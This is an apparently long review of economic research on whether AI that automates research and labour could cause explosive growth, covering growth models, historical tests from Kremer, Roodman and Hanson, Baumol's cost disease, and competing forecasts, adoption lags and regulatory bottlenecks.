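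The results imply that this kind of research should spend 29 to 44 percent of its budget on computing. American science and engineering departments spend about 6 percent of their budgets on equipment. If all research came to resemble computer vision, more of it would depend on computing, which investment can expand.

Their growth model divides λ into k for equipment and l for researchers. On the steady path:

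growth rate of A = (k + l) / (β − k) × population growth

They set l to 0.4 and β to 0.5. When equipment takes 34 percent of the research budget, k is about 0.21. With population growth of 1 percent a year, technology then grows 0.61 / 0.29 = 2.1 percent a year. Another version of their estimate gives 2.4 percent. These rates are 1.7 to 2 times the American average of 1.2 percent since 1948.

The effect on growth is lasting, but growth does not accelerate, because the supply of human researchers still limits progress. Under the formula, if k reached β, there would be no steady growth path and growth would accelerate. On these numbers, that happens when equipment takes about 56 percent of the research budget. Besiroglu and colleagues assume that k does not reach β.

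Their value for β is optimistic. It makes r for ordinary research about 0.85, compared with 0.46 for the American economy when technology multiplies only labour. If β is raised to match the lower figure, moving from a 6 percent equipment share to 34 percent still raises growth 1.8-fold, down from 2.3-fold. A bigger doubt is whether two computer vision tasks with plenty of labelled data can represent chemistry or medicine.

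### A simulation of the whole loop

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates this loop in the world economy. Investment buys chips and pays for research on chips and AI software. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, with more AI workers on each one. AI workers, people, machines and natural resources together produce output, and part of it goes back into AI. An imaginary planner who knows how automation will unfold chooses the investment that is best for consumers in the long run.

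Expanding the stock of machines quickly costs extra in the model. For example, if the adjustment cost parameter is one year, adding 10 percent to the stock in a year costs 5 percent more than the machines themselves, and doubling it in a year costs 50 percent more.

*GATE* keeps the technology of the wider economy fixed. Research in the simulation improves only chips and AI software, so growth comes from adding workers and machines. The simulation therefore tests how much growth this accumulation can produce, but it can't show whether AI researchers would speed up invention in other fields.

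Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, even without such invention, growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it does 50 to 70 percent. Their standard settings put σ at about 0.6. At that value, the ceiling formula for automated tasks implies that AI doing 30 percent of tasks can raise total labour only about 2.5-fold. That would support 20 percent growth for about five years, so AI must keep taking over more tasks quickly for growth to stay that fast.

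The standard settings also predict 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. So they tried a version in which companies underinvest in research, investors doubt that AI will ever do more than 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never find new jobs. Growth was still 12 percent when AI did 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

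The investment figures are harder to believe. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Adding underinvestment in research and doubtful investors to the model lowers this only to about 15 percent. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between the model and actual investment as some evidence that the world is investing too little, though they admit the model may be wrong in ways investors can see.

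The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of the gap. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that the model lets software on chips replace human labour in every task, though in practice many tasks would need robots. This assumption makes AI workers far too cheap in the jobs that are hardest to automate.

### Research fields that improve one another

Parity could also arrive in several research fields that help one another. Suppose AI does all the research on software and on chip design, and factories keep replacing old chips with new ones. Better software lets each chip run more researchers, and better designs make each new chip more powerful. Research effort in both fields then grows at the combined growth rate of software and chip performance:

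growth of software = r for software × combined growth

growth of chip performance = r for chips × combined growth

Adding the two lines shows that progress accelerates if the two values of r sum to more than 1. If both were 0.6, progress would slow down in either field alone but accelerate in the two together.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for any number of connected fields and adds the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

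In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automation covers all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years, which means only that the model stops being useful at that point. The result still suggests that AI matching human researchers in one field could have large effects in others, as long as AI also does a little of the work there. Anton Korinek, one of the paper's four authors, leads research at Anthropic, a company with a commercial interest in how people judge such forecasts.

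### The loop inside AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues compared the actual gain in research productivity with the gain needed for acceleration. The actual gain was about 9 percent for each point on an index of AI capabilities, and the gain needed was 15 percent. Their comparison left out economic feedback.

They also derive a condition that includes the money AI brings in, but they have not estimated it. A rough version follows from their other figures, if computing power has half the weight in research and data is not a constraint:

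e + 1.5 × y > 15 percent

Here e is the rise in research productivity from a one-point gain in capabilities, and y is the rise in the money available for chips. If y is 1 percent, e must be about 14 percent. If y is more than about 4 percent, the current e of 9 percent is enough.

For the world economy, y is probably close to zero so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. For an AI company, y could be several percent, since these companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. The feedback could therefore operate through company budgets long before it visibly affected national output.

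This is a reason to think that acceleration is closer than the comparison of 9 and 15 percent suggests. But the whole industry, unlike a single company, cannot buy more chips without substantially raising their price. Revenue also grows for reasons other than better models.

The economic loop also depends on abilities that customers will pay for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these broad abilities from the narrow ones that help improve algorithms. AI that was excellent at optimising its own code and poor at everything else could sustain a software loop but would bring in little money to buy chips.

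### Land, energy and materials

Once AI labour is abundant, physical resources are the most obvious inputs left in fixed supply. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, built-up areas could expand 67-fold across the world's habitable land, and energy use could grow about 1,100-fold if people captured all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

If output grew 30 percent a year and each unit still needed as much land and energy as it does today, the land would run out after 16 years and the energy after 27. By the time the land ran out, buildings would have replaced every farm and forest. If people kept nine tenths of the habitable land free of buildings, the remaining tenth would run out after about seven years. Taller buildings and more efficient equipment would extend all these periods. The planet therefore has room for a period of explosive growth, though possibly a short one.

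Energy is accumulable for now, because an economy can spend output on solar panels and reactors. Its price would also have to rise a lot before AI workers became uneconomic. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, which is deliberately cautious about electricity, puts the annual cost of an AI worker at about $6,250 for electricity and $6,250 for the chip. Electricity could become seven times as expensive before the total reached $50,000. In the very long run, heat might be a tighter limit than energy supply, because computers turn the electricity they use into heat. *GATE* includes a limit of this kind.

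Materials fall between land and energy. Mining companies can dig more, and engineers can often replace a scarce metal with a common one, but opening a mine takes years.

The speed of construction may limit growth before the planet's physical capacity does. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that explosive growth requires the world's stock of machines, buildings and power stations to grow about 30 percent a year. China's economy sustained growth of around 10 percent a year while catching up with richer countries, and reached about 15 percent in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help double that peak rate. AI might do so in engineering and construction, but it has less influence over whether people will accept a new power line or data centre near their homes. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report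 in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

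## Testing the models against past growth

The feedback loop between output and research has a precedent. For most of history, higher output supported a larger population, and so more inventors. If the growth models are right, growth should have accelerated while higher output raised population, and stopped accelerating once higher output no longer had that effect.

### Kremer's test

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so a population twice as large improves technology twice as fast. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until people are back near subsistence, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. Together, they imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size.

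*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) provides evidence for the Malthusian half. It compares pre-industrial societies and finds that better technology had made populations larger but not significantly richer.

Kremer compared estimates of world population with the population growth that followed, using 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year. Growth averaged roughly 0.04 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, 0.07 percent from then until 1600, and 2 percent in the 1960s.

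Two rising series can match by chance, so Kremer also considered a version in which technology's growth depends on its existing level and not on population. This version would fit the long record only if each doubling of technology made it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up.

Kremer's most original evidence comes from regions that lost contact with one another. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. If all four regions started with similar technology and population density, the largest region had the most inventors and should have advanced furthest by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact. The last column of the table gives the predictions of Kremer's model after he set its strength to match the Old World.

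| Region | Land, million km² | People in 1500, millions | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australia had hunter-gatherers. Tasmania lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang. Kremer calculates that the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 if population had no effect on technology.

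That is suggestive, but four regions is a small sample, and a large land mass has other advantages, such as more species to domesticate. The model also predicts far too few people in the Americas. It matches the Old World only if population raises growth about six times as strongly as in the test on world population.

### Falling birth rates

Kremer's model can also explain why the acceleration ended. Technology advanced faster as population grew, until output was growing faster than population could, and incomes rose. Above a certain income, families had fewer children. Davidson dates this change, the demographic transition, to about 1880.

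The timing fits reasonably well. By Kremer's figures, growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century, and it has stayed near 2 percent in the leading economies since. Davidson's post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that models in which ideas get harder to find are consistent with both periods, because rising output increased population only in the first. Steady growth since 1880 is therefore weak evidence against acceleration if AI restores the feedback loop.

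The end of the loop explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it then stayed so steady. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7 percent. In a semi-endogenous model, a rising share of people in research could have offset the slower population growth. That probably happened, but it means two trends roughly cancelled out for more than a century, which the theory doesn't require.

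### Roodman's accelerating curve

Roodman fitted one equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is world output, s sets the scale, δ (delta) mainly allows for depreciation, and B measures how much growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the first term by 46 percent.

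This fits modern estimates of the returns to research only if land mattered little in production. In a Malthusian economy, population grows with output but land does not, so the condition r + d > 1 holds when r exceeds the weight of land in production. Kremer considers weights of a third and a tenth. If r is 0.3, growth would narrowly fail to accelerate with a weight of a third. With a weight of a tenth, the same r and λ at 1, each doubling of output would speed up growth by 59 percent, fairly close to Roodman's figure.

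Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reports a similar problem. When Garfinkel estimated a key parameter from more recent data, the model no longer clearly predicted accelerating growth. He also thinks the model probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before industrialisation.

A companion essay, Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), tests how well the equation predicts later data from earlier data. Roodman fitted it to world output up to a given date, simulated many futures and compared them with the next real figure. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations based on data through 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, while the four since 1990 were low in the simulated range. The equation underestimated the Industrial Revolution and overestimated recent growth,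 even though it fits the full 12,000 years well.

Because growth in the equation keeps accelerating, output becomes infinite at a finite date, with a median of 2047. Roodman sees this as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could take off or collapse, rather than as a literal prediction. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources and output then falls to zero.

The predicted dates still provide a useful check. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, probably as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked in 1968 and has since halved. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, his median date was 2031, or 2022 with another economist's output estimates. Adding 19 more years of data made the first date 16 years later. Because the date recedes almost as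 fast as time passes, it is of little use for predicting when growth will take off.

The equation leaves out birth rates, so it cannot account for the demographic transition. Its recent errors are a reason not to extend the curve into the future, but they are also what one would expect if falling birth rates had broken the feedback loop.

The equation is also a much worse fit for income per person, which is more closely related to technology. Roodman fits it to income per person in the world and in France, which he uses to represent the leading economies. In both cases, the median simulation reaches infinity by 6600 BC.

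### Hanson's separate growth modes

The same history could instead consist of a few long periods of steady growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, identifies three such modes. World output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode and every 909 years in the farming mode. In his preferred model, the industrial mode becomes dominant only around 2020, and output eventually doubles every 6.3 years. If the next mode were faster by a similar factor, output would double about every two weeks.

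World output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, three times as long as Hanson predicted it would eventually take in the industrial mode. The doubling time was roughly 15 years when he was writing, so growth has since moved further from his prediction. His forecast of a still faster mode also relies on only three earlier jumps, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations.

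Roodman found an apparent arithmetic error in one of Hanson's inputs. For about 750,000 BC, Hanson uses a population of half a million, which comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. But the area and population density in that paper multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman contacted him, Weiss readily assumed the paper contained an error. If the area and density are right, the population was already larger than the 4 million estimated for 10,000 BC, and it did not grow steadily during the hunting mode. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson describes the data on the hunting and early farming eras as poor.

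*A note on historical economic growth* treats both continuous acceleration and a new growth mode as possible explanations of the past two centuries of growth, and Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that it is still unclear which is right. The answer matters for AI because continuous acceleration would be a reason to expect growth to speed up again, while a new growth mode would show only that growth can jump.

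### Population estimates from the 1970s

Kremer, Roodman and Hanson reach different conclusions from much of the same data. All three rely on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones joked that they had not often "pulled numbers out of the sky." Their figures for before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology rather than censuses. Roodman allows for errors of 100 percent in the population estimate for 10,000 BC, 75 percent for AD 1 and 25 percent for 1700.

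Estimates of output are even weaker. Roodman assumes that income per person was at subsistence level in 10,000 BC. He fills many of the later gaps before 1500 by assuming that it rose and fell with population, so most of the early output figures are derived from population figures. As a result, average income in his series falls slightly after the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe.

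Kremer found the same pattern in three other sets of population estimates, but these sets are not independent, because authors have long copied and adjusted one another's figures. To allow for error, Roodman tried raising all the early figures, then lowering them all, which moved the median date of infinity only to 2043 or 2050. These tests could not show what would happen if some figures were too high and others too low.

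The data show that growth was extremely slow for thousands of years and is now far faster, but they are too poor to show whether it rose gradually before 1700 or stayed flat and then jumped. That is the main difference between Roodman's curve and Hanson's modes.

### Other explanations of the Industrial Revolution

Population does not explain why industrialisation began in Britain. In 1750 China had about 225 million people, and all of Europe had about 140 million. Kremer accepts that political and economic institutions can matter more than population over short periods or between countries, but he expects their effects to average out over thousands of years.

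*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) includes both explanations in one model. People and ideas reinforce each other, but arguably the most important change was that institutions such as property rights began to give inventors a larger share of output.

If institutions were the decisive cause of past growth, large numbers of AI researchers would not guarantee faster growth. A country might gain little from them if its laws stopped companies from testing or selling their inventions. But many countries already have institutions that reward invention, so AI would not have to create them. Growth would then depend more on policy, but it could still speed up.

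Oded Galor and David Weil give education a larger role. In their theory, better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. This theory would support the case that AI speeds up progress, because copying a trained model costs far less than educating a person.

Philippon (2023) finds in *Additive Growth* that productivity usually rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. AI could increase it again, but three past increases are too few to predict when or by how much.

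### East Asia and the United States

Clancy and Besiroglu also argued about more recent growth. Besiroglu pointed out that China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea had achieved double-digit growth. Clancy replied that a sudden increase in intelligence had not caused this growth.

East Asian economies built factories, trained workers and reorganised production several times faster than rich countries do today, which supports Besiroglu's argument that a growing digital workforce could raise output quickly. But they were largely adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, so their growth is not evidence that invention can be equally fast. Japan's growth slowed as it caught up, and an economy already using the best available technology could not grow by copying others.

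The United States is a better test of invention because it has long been at or near the technological frontier. Clancy points to the country's steady growth of about 2 percent a year through electrification and the spread of computers. Besiroglu answered that neither technology could fully replace human labour, so neither restored the feedback loop. Models of gradual automation also predict steady growth.

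His answer is reasonable, but it means the American record cannot confirm his theory either, since nothing has yet replaced human researchers. The record is more relevant to AI that only assists researchers, provided it takes over tasks no faster than earlier machines did.

Growth may be less steady than it looks. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by constant amounts. (The first author is Callum Jones, not Charles Jones.) If productivity starts by growing 2 percent a year and keeps rising by the same amount, it doubles in 50 years, and its growth rate falls to 1 percent. At a constant 2 percent, it would have risen 2.7-fold. If this pattern holds, AI would have to offset a gradual slowdown before growth could visibly accelerate.

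### How much weight history can bear

Forecasts depend heavily on which part of history forecasters consider. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by an average of less than 5 percent a year until 2100. The organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000, but not the longer-run acceleration in growth. Davidson gives more weight to the recent trend when forecasting the near future, and to the long-run acceleration when forecasting later decades.

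That approach is sensible for someone who knows nothing about the causes of growth, but AI that could replace researchers would change those causes. A forecast should therefore depend more on what AI can do, and on the values of r and d, than on either trend. The past is strong evidence that a tenfold acceleration is possible, since by Davidson's figures world growth rose from about 0.3 to 3 percent a year within a few hundred years. It is only moderate evidence for the loop between people and ideas, and it can't be used to reliably predict when the next acceleration will happen or how fast it will be.

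## Converting faster invention into economic growth

A century of technological progress in a decade would mean technology growing about 10 percent a year. In the growth models, technology is an average across the whole economy, so output would grow at least as fast. But AI researchers could transform some industries and leave others almost unchanged. How much their inventions add to gross domestic product (GDP) depends on what people buy.

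### Baumol's cost disease

When an industry becomes much more productive, its products become cheap. If people then spend a smaller share of their income on them, further progress in that industry adds less to GDP. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 20 make software and 80 care for the sick and elderly. People want software and care in fixed proportions, and prices reflect the work each takes. AI researchers then invent tools that make software workers ten times as productive every decade, while care takes as much work as before. Workers no longer needed in software become carers.

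| | Productivity in software | Software's share of spending | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 20 percent | 100 | 4.3 percent |
| After 10 years | 10 | 2.4 percent | 122 | 0.5 percent |
| After 20 years | 100 | 0.25 percent | 125 | 0.05 percent |

Software keeps improving 26 percent a year, but economic growth almost stops. Even if software took no workers to produce, output could not rise above 125, because 100 carers can look after only 25 percent more people than 80 can.

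The "disease" is the rising relative cost of care. After ten years, carers can buy 22 percent more with their wages although they are no more productive, because care homes must compete with software companies for staff. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a think-tank essay criticising explosive-growth models, gives the example of baristas, who earn over $17 an hour in Washington, while the average wage in India is $2 to $3. The difference comes from the productivity of the rest of the American economy, not from anything baristas do.

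The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two products. If it is 0.5, the first tenfold improvement in software raises output 34 percent instead of 22. If it is 1, software keeps its 20 percent share of spending, and every tenfold improvement raises output 58 percent. If it is 2, the first tenfold improvement raises output 180 percent, and software's share of spending rises to 71 percent. Historical evidence suggests a value below 1 for broad categories of spending. For example, televisions have become cheap, while health care and child care have taken up a larger share of household budgets.

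The example also assumes that AI researchers invent nothing that makes carers more productive. A capable care robot would remove the limit. The effect of faster invention on GDP therefore depends less on the number of inventions than on whether they raise productivity in the industries where most money is spent.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are already exploding and that growth theory allows double-digit growth. They show that a textbook model produces such growth once machines replace labour. But they consider growth above 10 percent in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and do not call it a forecast.

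They list five assumptions that must all hold for growth to reach double digits.

**Fast automation of the whole economy.** If output grew 10 percent a year for 15 years instead of 2 percent, it would end up 3.1 times as high. To reach that level, the ceiling formula for automated tasks implies that AI would have to take over 43 percent of the economy's tasks if σ is 0.5, or 55 percent if σ is 0.3, and do practically unlimited work on them. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of the economy, so AI would also have to do a good deal of physical work. If AI did no physical work, their most favourable estimate is a gain of 48 percent. Spread over 15 years, that would add 2.6 points a year to the usual 2 percent, for total growth of about 4.6 percent a year, almost exactly what Moll and Imas suggest.

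Turning faster invention into economic growth depends partly on continued high spending on what AI automates. Moll and Imas expect money to shift toward messy jobs, scarce physical inputs, and services that people value partly for the human relationship, which is Baumol's cost disease again. Erdil gave Patel travel agents as an example of a messy job. AI that books flights perfectly would not replace them, because booking is only a small part of what they do.

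Faster invention might not raise growth if demand for the output is weak. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and harvest coconuts and ten people own the capital. If machines took over the work, the workers would have no wages to spend. Firms expecting weak demand might then invest less, and output could even shrink. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes to investment, which shrinks the consumer market and could make inventing new products less profitable.

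The owners could spend their income on more machines, as they do in Besiroglu's feedback loop, and that spending would count toward GDP. The foundation's essay warns that this could lead to production far beyond what consumers want, as with China's ghost cities. But its author also argues that governments and central banks can correct a general shortage of demand. Weak demand could therefore cause a recession or delay growth, but it need not limit growth permanently if policy responds.

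**No AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value.** If attacks destroyed the same share of output every year, output would be lower but would grow just as fast. To hold growth at 5 percent in an economy that would otherwise grow 10 percent, attacks would have to destroy about an extra 5 percent of output each year. One severe attack could do great harm, but cyber damage seems the least likely of the five obstacles to keep growth low for 15 years.

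In theory, double-digit economic growth doesn't strictly require explosive technology growth from automated research. Growth in the *GATE* model exceeds 20 percent a year without any invention outside computing, and Moll and Imas attribute the growth explosion in their textbook model to machines replacing labour. If research turned out to be hard to automate, double-digit growth would be less likely but still possible.

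The case against double-digit growth therefore depends mainly on how fast automation spreads through physical and personal services.

### Forecasts from insiders and economists

Moll and Imas recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year. The table applies this method to the forecasts they discuss, assuming each rate lasts 15 years.

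| Forecast | Yearly growth | Output after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 2 percent | 1.3 times |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4 to 5 percent | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10 to 15 percent | 4.2 to 8.1 times |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay "Situational Awareness" | 30 percent | 51 times |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, as Moll and Imas read him | 100 percent | 33,000 times |

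The last row may be unfair to Douglas, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean a doubling every year, but three doublings in a decade would also fit the phrase and would require growth of only 23 percent a year.

Working out the income level that a growth forecast implies is a useful check on careless forecasts, but a level that seems too high may still be right. Growth of 2 percent a year makes people about seven times as rich in a century, which might also have sounded absurd in advance.

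24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) reports Musk's guess that AI will roughly double US GDP growth in 2027, from about 2 percent to about 4 percent, far above any mainstream forecast.

Anthropic's economists are more cautious than its chief executive. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model three paths to 2030 without assigning probabilities. GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

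In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), Diane Coyle compares the three scenarios, in which growth reaches 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent a year, with past growth. The spread of broadband in the late 1990s added about one percentage point to American growth and took it to around 5 percent, so the substantial scenario, at 5.4 percent, would match that boom. The extreme scenario, at 15.4 percent, would match China's best years.

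A single year of 15 percent growth is much easier to reach than a decade of it. In the model, growth surges while AI takes over tasks, and the surge could fade once AI has taken over most cognitive tasks. But the model leaves out advances in robotics, which could keep growth high for longer.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do. When they entered the median answers into the model, the results were close to those of the substantial scenario.

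Clancy's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (*Asterisk*, 2026) uses forecasts collected by the economist Tom Cunningham. Almost all the economists expected AI's effect on growth to be below 3 percent a year, while people in the AI industry expected far more, in some cases 30 percent. One of the economists' forecasts in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) is that generative AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade after most businesses adopt it, which would make productivity about 16 percent higher by the end of that decade.

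Economists disagree with one another too. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. They used the same formula but reached very different results because their assumptions differed. The formula essentially multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving. If AI saves 25 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy, the gain is about 1.3 percent. If it saves 30 percent on tasks that make up 25 percent, the gain is 7.5 percent. Either figure could be reasonable for AI that assists workers, but the formula was not meant for AI that replaces them throughout the economy.

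Growth can also be estimated from investment. Wachter and Wachter, one at the Wharton School and the other at the investment firm Point72, calculate how much growth would fit the industry's forecasts. They find a total of 5 to 58 percentage points of extra GDP growth by 2030, and expected long-term growth of about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. These figures reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

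Exchanging arguments has done little to bring the two sides together. Clancy describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 skilled forecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. The median estimate was initially 5 percent among the forecasters and 25 percent among the AI experts. After the two groups read each other's reasoning, the forecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the experts' stayed at 25 percent. In a later study, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, and their forecasts did not converge either.

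Clancy concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people rely on the beliefs they started with. That is probably true of arguments about economic models. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* similarly argues that Jones and Tonetti's model is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks AI is different, because its basic parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years earlier. But the tournament took place before most of the recent progress in AI, and better evidence about which jobs AI can do could still change minds.

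In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20 percent, so MacAskill's side can think it will probably lose and still consider the bet a good one.

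### Adoption

Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve found such a lag in data up to mid-2026. They report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption was growing rapidly, but most firms used AI very little or not at all. Its effect on productivity was still small, and they attribute a recent rise in American productivity mainly to causes that predate generative AI.

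Building data centres has not added much either. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that it has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. The estimate rises to about 0.6 percent when it includes the effect of higher share prices on spending. Furman thinks AI is also starting to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs debatable. These findings are good evidence that adoption takes time, but little evidence of how large the eventual effect will be, because they are mostly about AI that assists workers and cannot yet do their whole jobs.

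Some of Clancy's "billion little bottlenecks" would slow adoption even if AI could do a whole job. A robot might have to learn a trade at the pace of a human apprentice, because a workplace produces examples no faster than that. Companies might shorten this delay by copying what one robot had learned to all the others. Clancy also points out that some work is competitive. If rival advertisers, political parties or companies fighting over patents all used vast amounts of AI, their efforts could largely cancel out.

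### Regulation

Other items on Clancy's list are legal. In the United States, carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission and environmental reviews, and autonomous aircraft need clearance from the aviation regulator. New drugs need clinical trials, so inventing any number of cancer compounds would not by itself produce treatments, as the economist Luis Garicano told Mounk. Clancy expects governments to update such rules, but slowly, because democratic politics is slow.

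Besiroglu replied that AI could increase output so much that companies and governments would have very strong reasons to remove or avoid the rules. He also argued that AI would be hard to suppress. When he and Clancy spoke, the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $10,000 ten years later. Enforcing a ban could then require unprecedented surveillance.

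Cheap training makes it hard to stop people from building AI, but restricting its use could be much easier. A hospital that may employ only licensed doctors cannot replace them with software, however little the software costs to train. Besiroglu concedes that regulation will probably keep AI out of some services, and that regulation has arguably slowed nuclear energy and human genetic modification.

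Britain banned the export of many textile machines from the late eighteenth century until 1843, but skilled workers carried the designs abroad anyway, which shows how hard it is for one country to keep a valuable technology from others. Yet many countries have each restricted nuclear power at home without a worldwide agreement. The nuclear example is closer to Clancy's concern, although AI offers larger gains and doesn't need a project the size of a reactor for each new use.

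Besiroglu also raises the possibility that if AI made most human labour worthless, workers would lose bargaining power, governments could automate the suppression of protest, and the people who profited from AI could shape the rules. Clancy objects that this assumes AI has already become powerful enough to overturn politics. If bottlenecks kept AI less powerful than that, there would also be less pressure to remove them.

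The foundation's essay raises a broader institutional problem. China's rapid growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu use as a precedent, started from a much lower level of income. A rich country growing 30 percent a year would have to approve and build more each decade than it had in its entire history, which the essay's author thinks would require large violations of property rights. This is a serious objection to 30 percent growth within current laws, but a less serious one to growth of 5 or even 10 percent.

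Regulation could easily delay growth in medicine, transport and construction, even if it didn't block growth everywhere. Baumol's cost disease would make these industries among the most important.

### Broad automation or research

AI companies often predict a "country of geniuses", in which superhuman AI researchers solve problems that people could not. Ege Erdil and his former colleague Matthew Barnett have argued that most of AI's economic value will instead come from automating ordinary work. They discuss both possibilities in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*.

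The size of the labour market supports the view that automating work outside research would also raise growth. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that 65 to 70 percent of world output goes to paying workers, whereas even rich countries spend only a few percent on research. In their literature review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that using AI in production typically speeds up growth, and that using it in research speeds growth up further. But if AI automates only research, people will still limit how quickly its inventions are made and delivered.

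In the Anthropic scenarios, broad automation adds more to growth than faster research does. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, compared with a 32 percent rise in GDP overall. The effect is small because physical tasks hold research back and new ideas take years to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues call the productivity estimate a likely lower bound, because the model stops in 2030 and omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

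That feedback is the best reply to Erdil and Barnett. AI could match human researchers in software or chip design years before it can do most other jobs, and its inventions could then make robots and AI workers cheaper. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating software research and a little of the work elsewhere was enough. Research's share of output is also a poor guide to its value, because anyone can use an idea once someone has found it.

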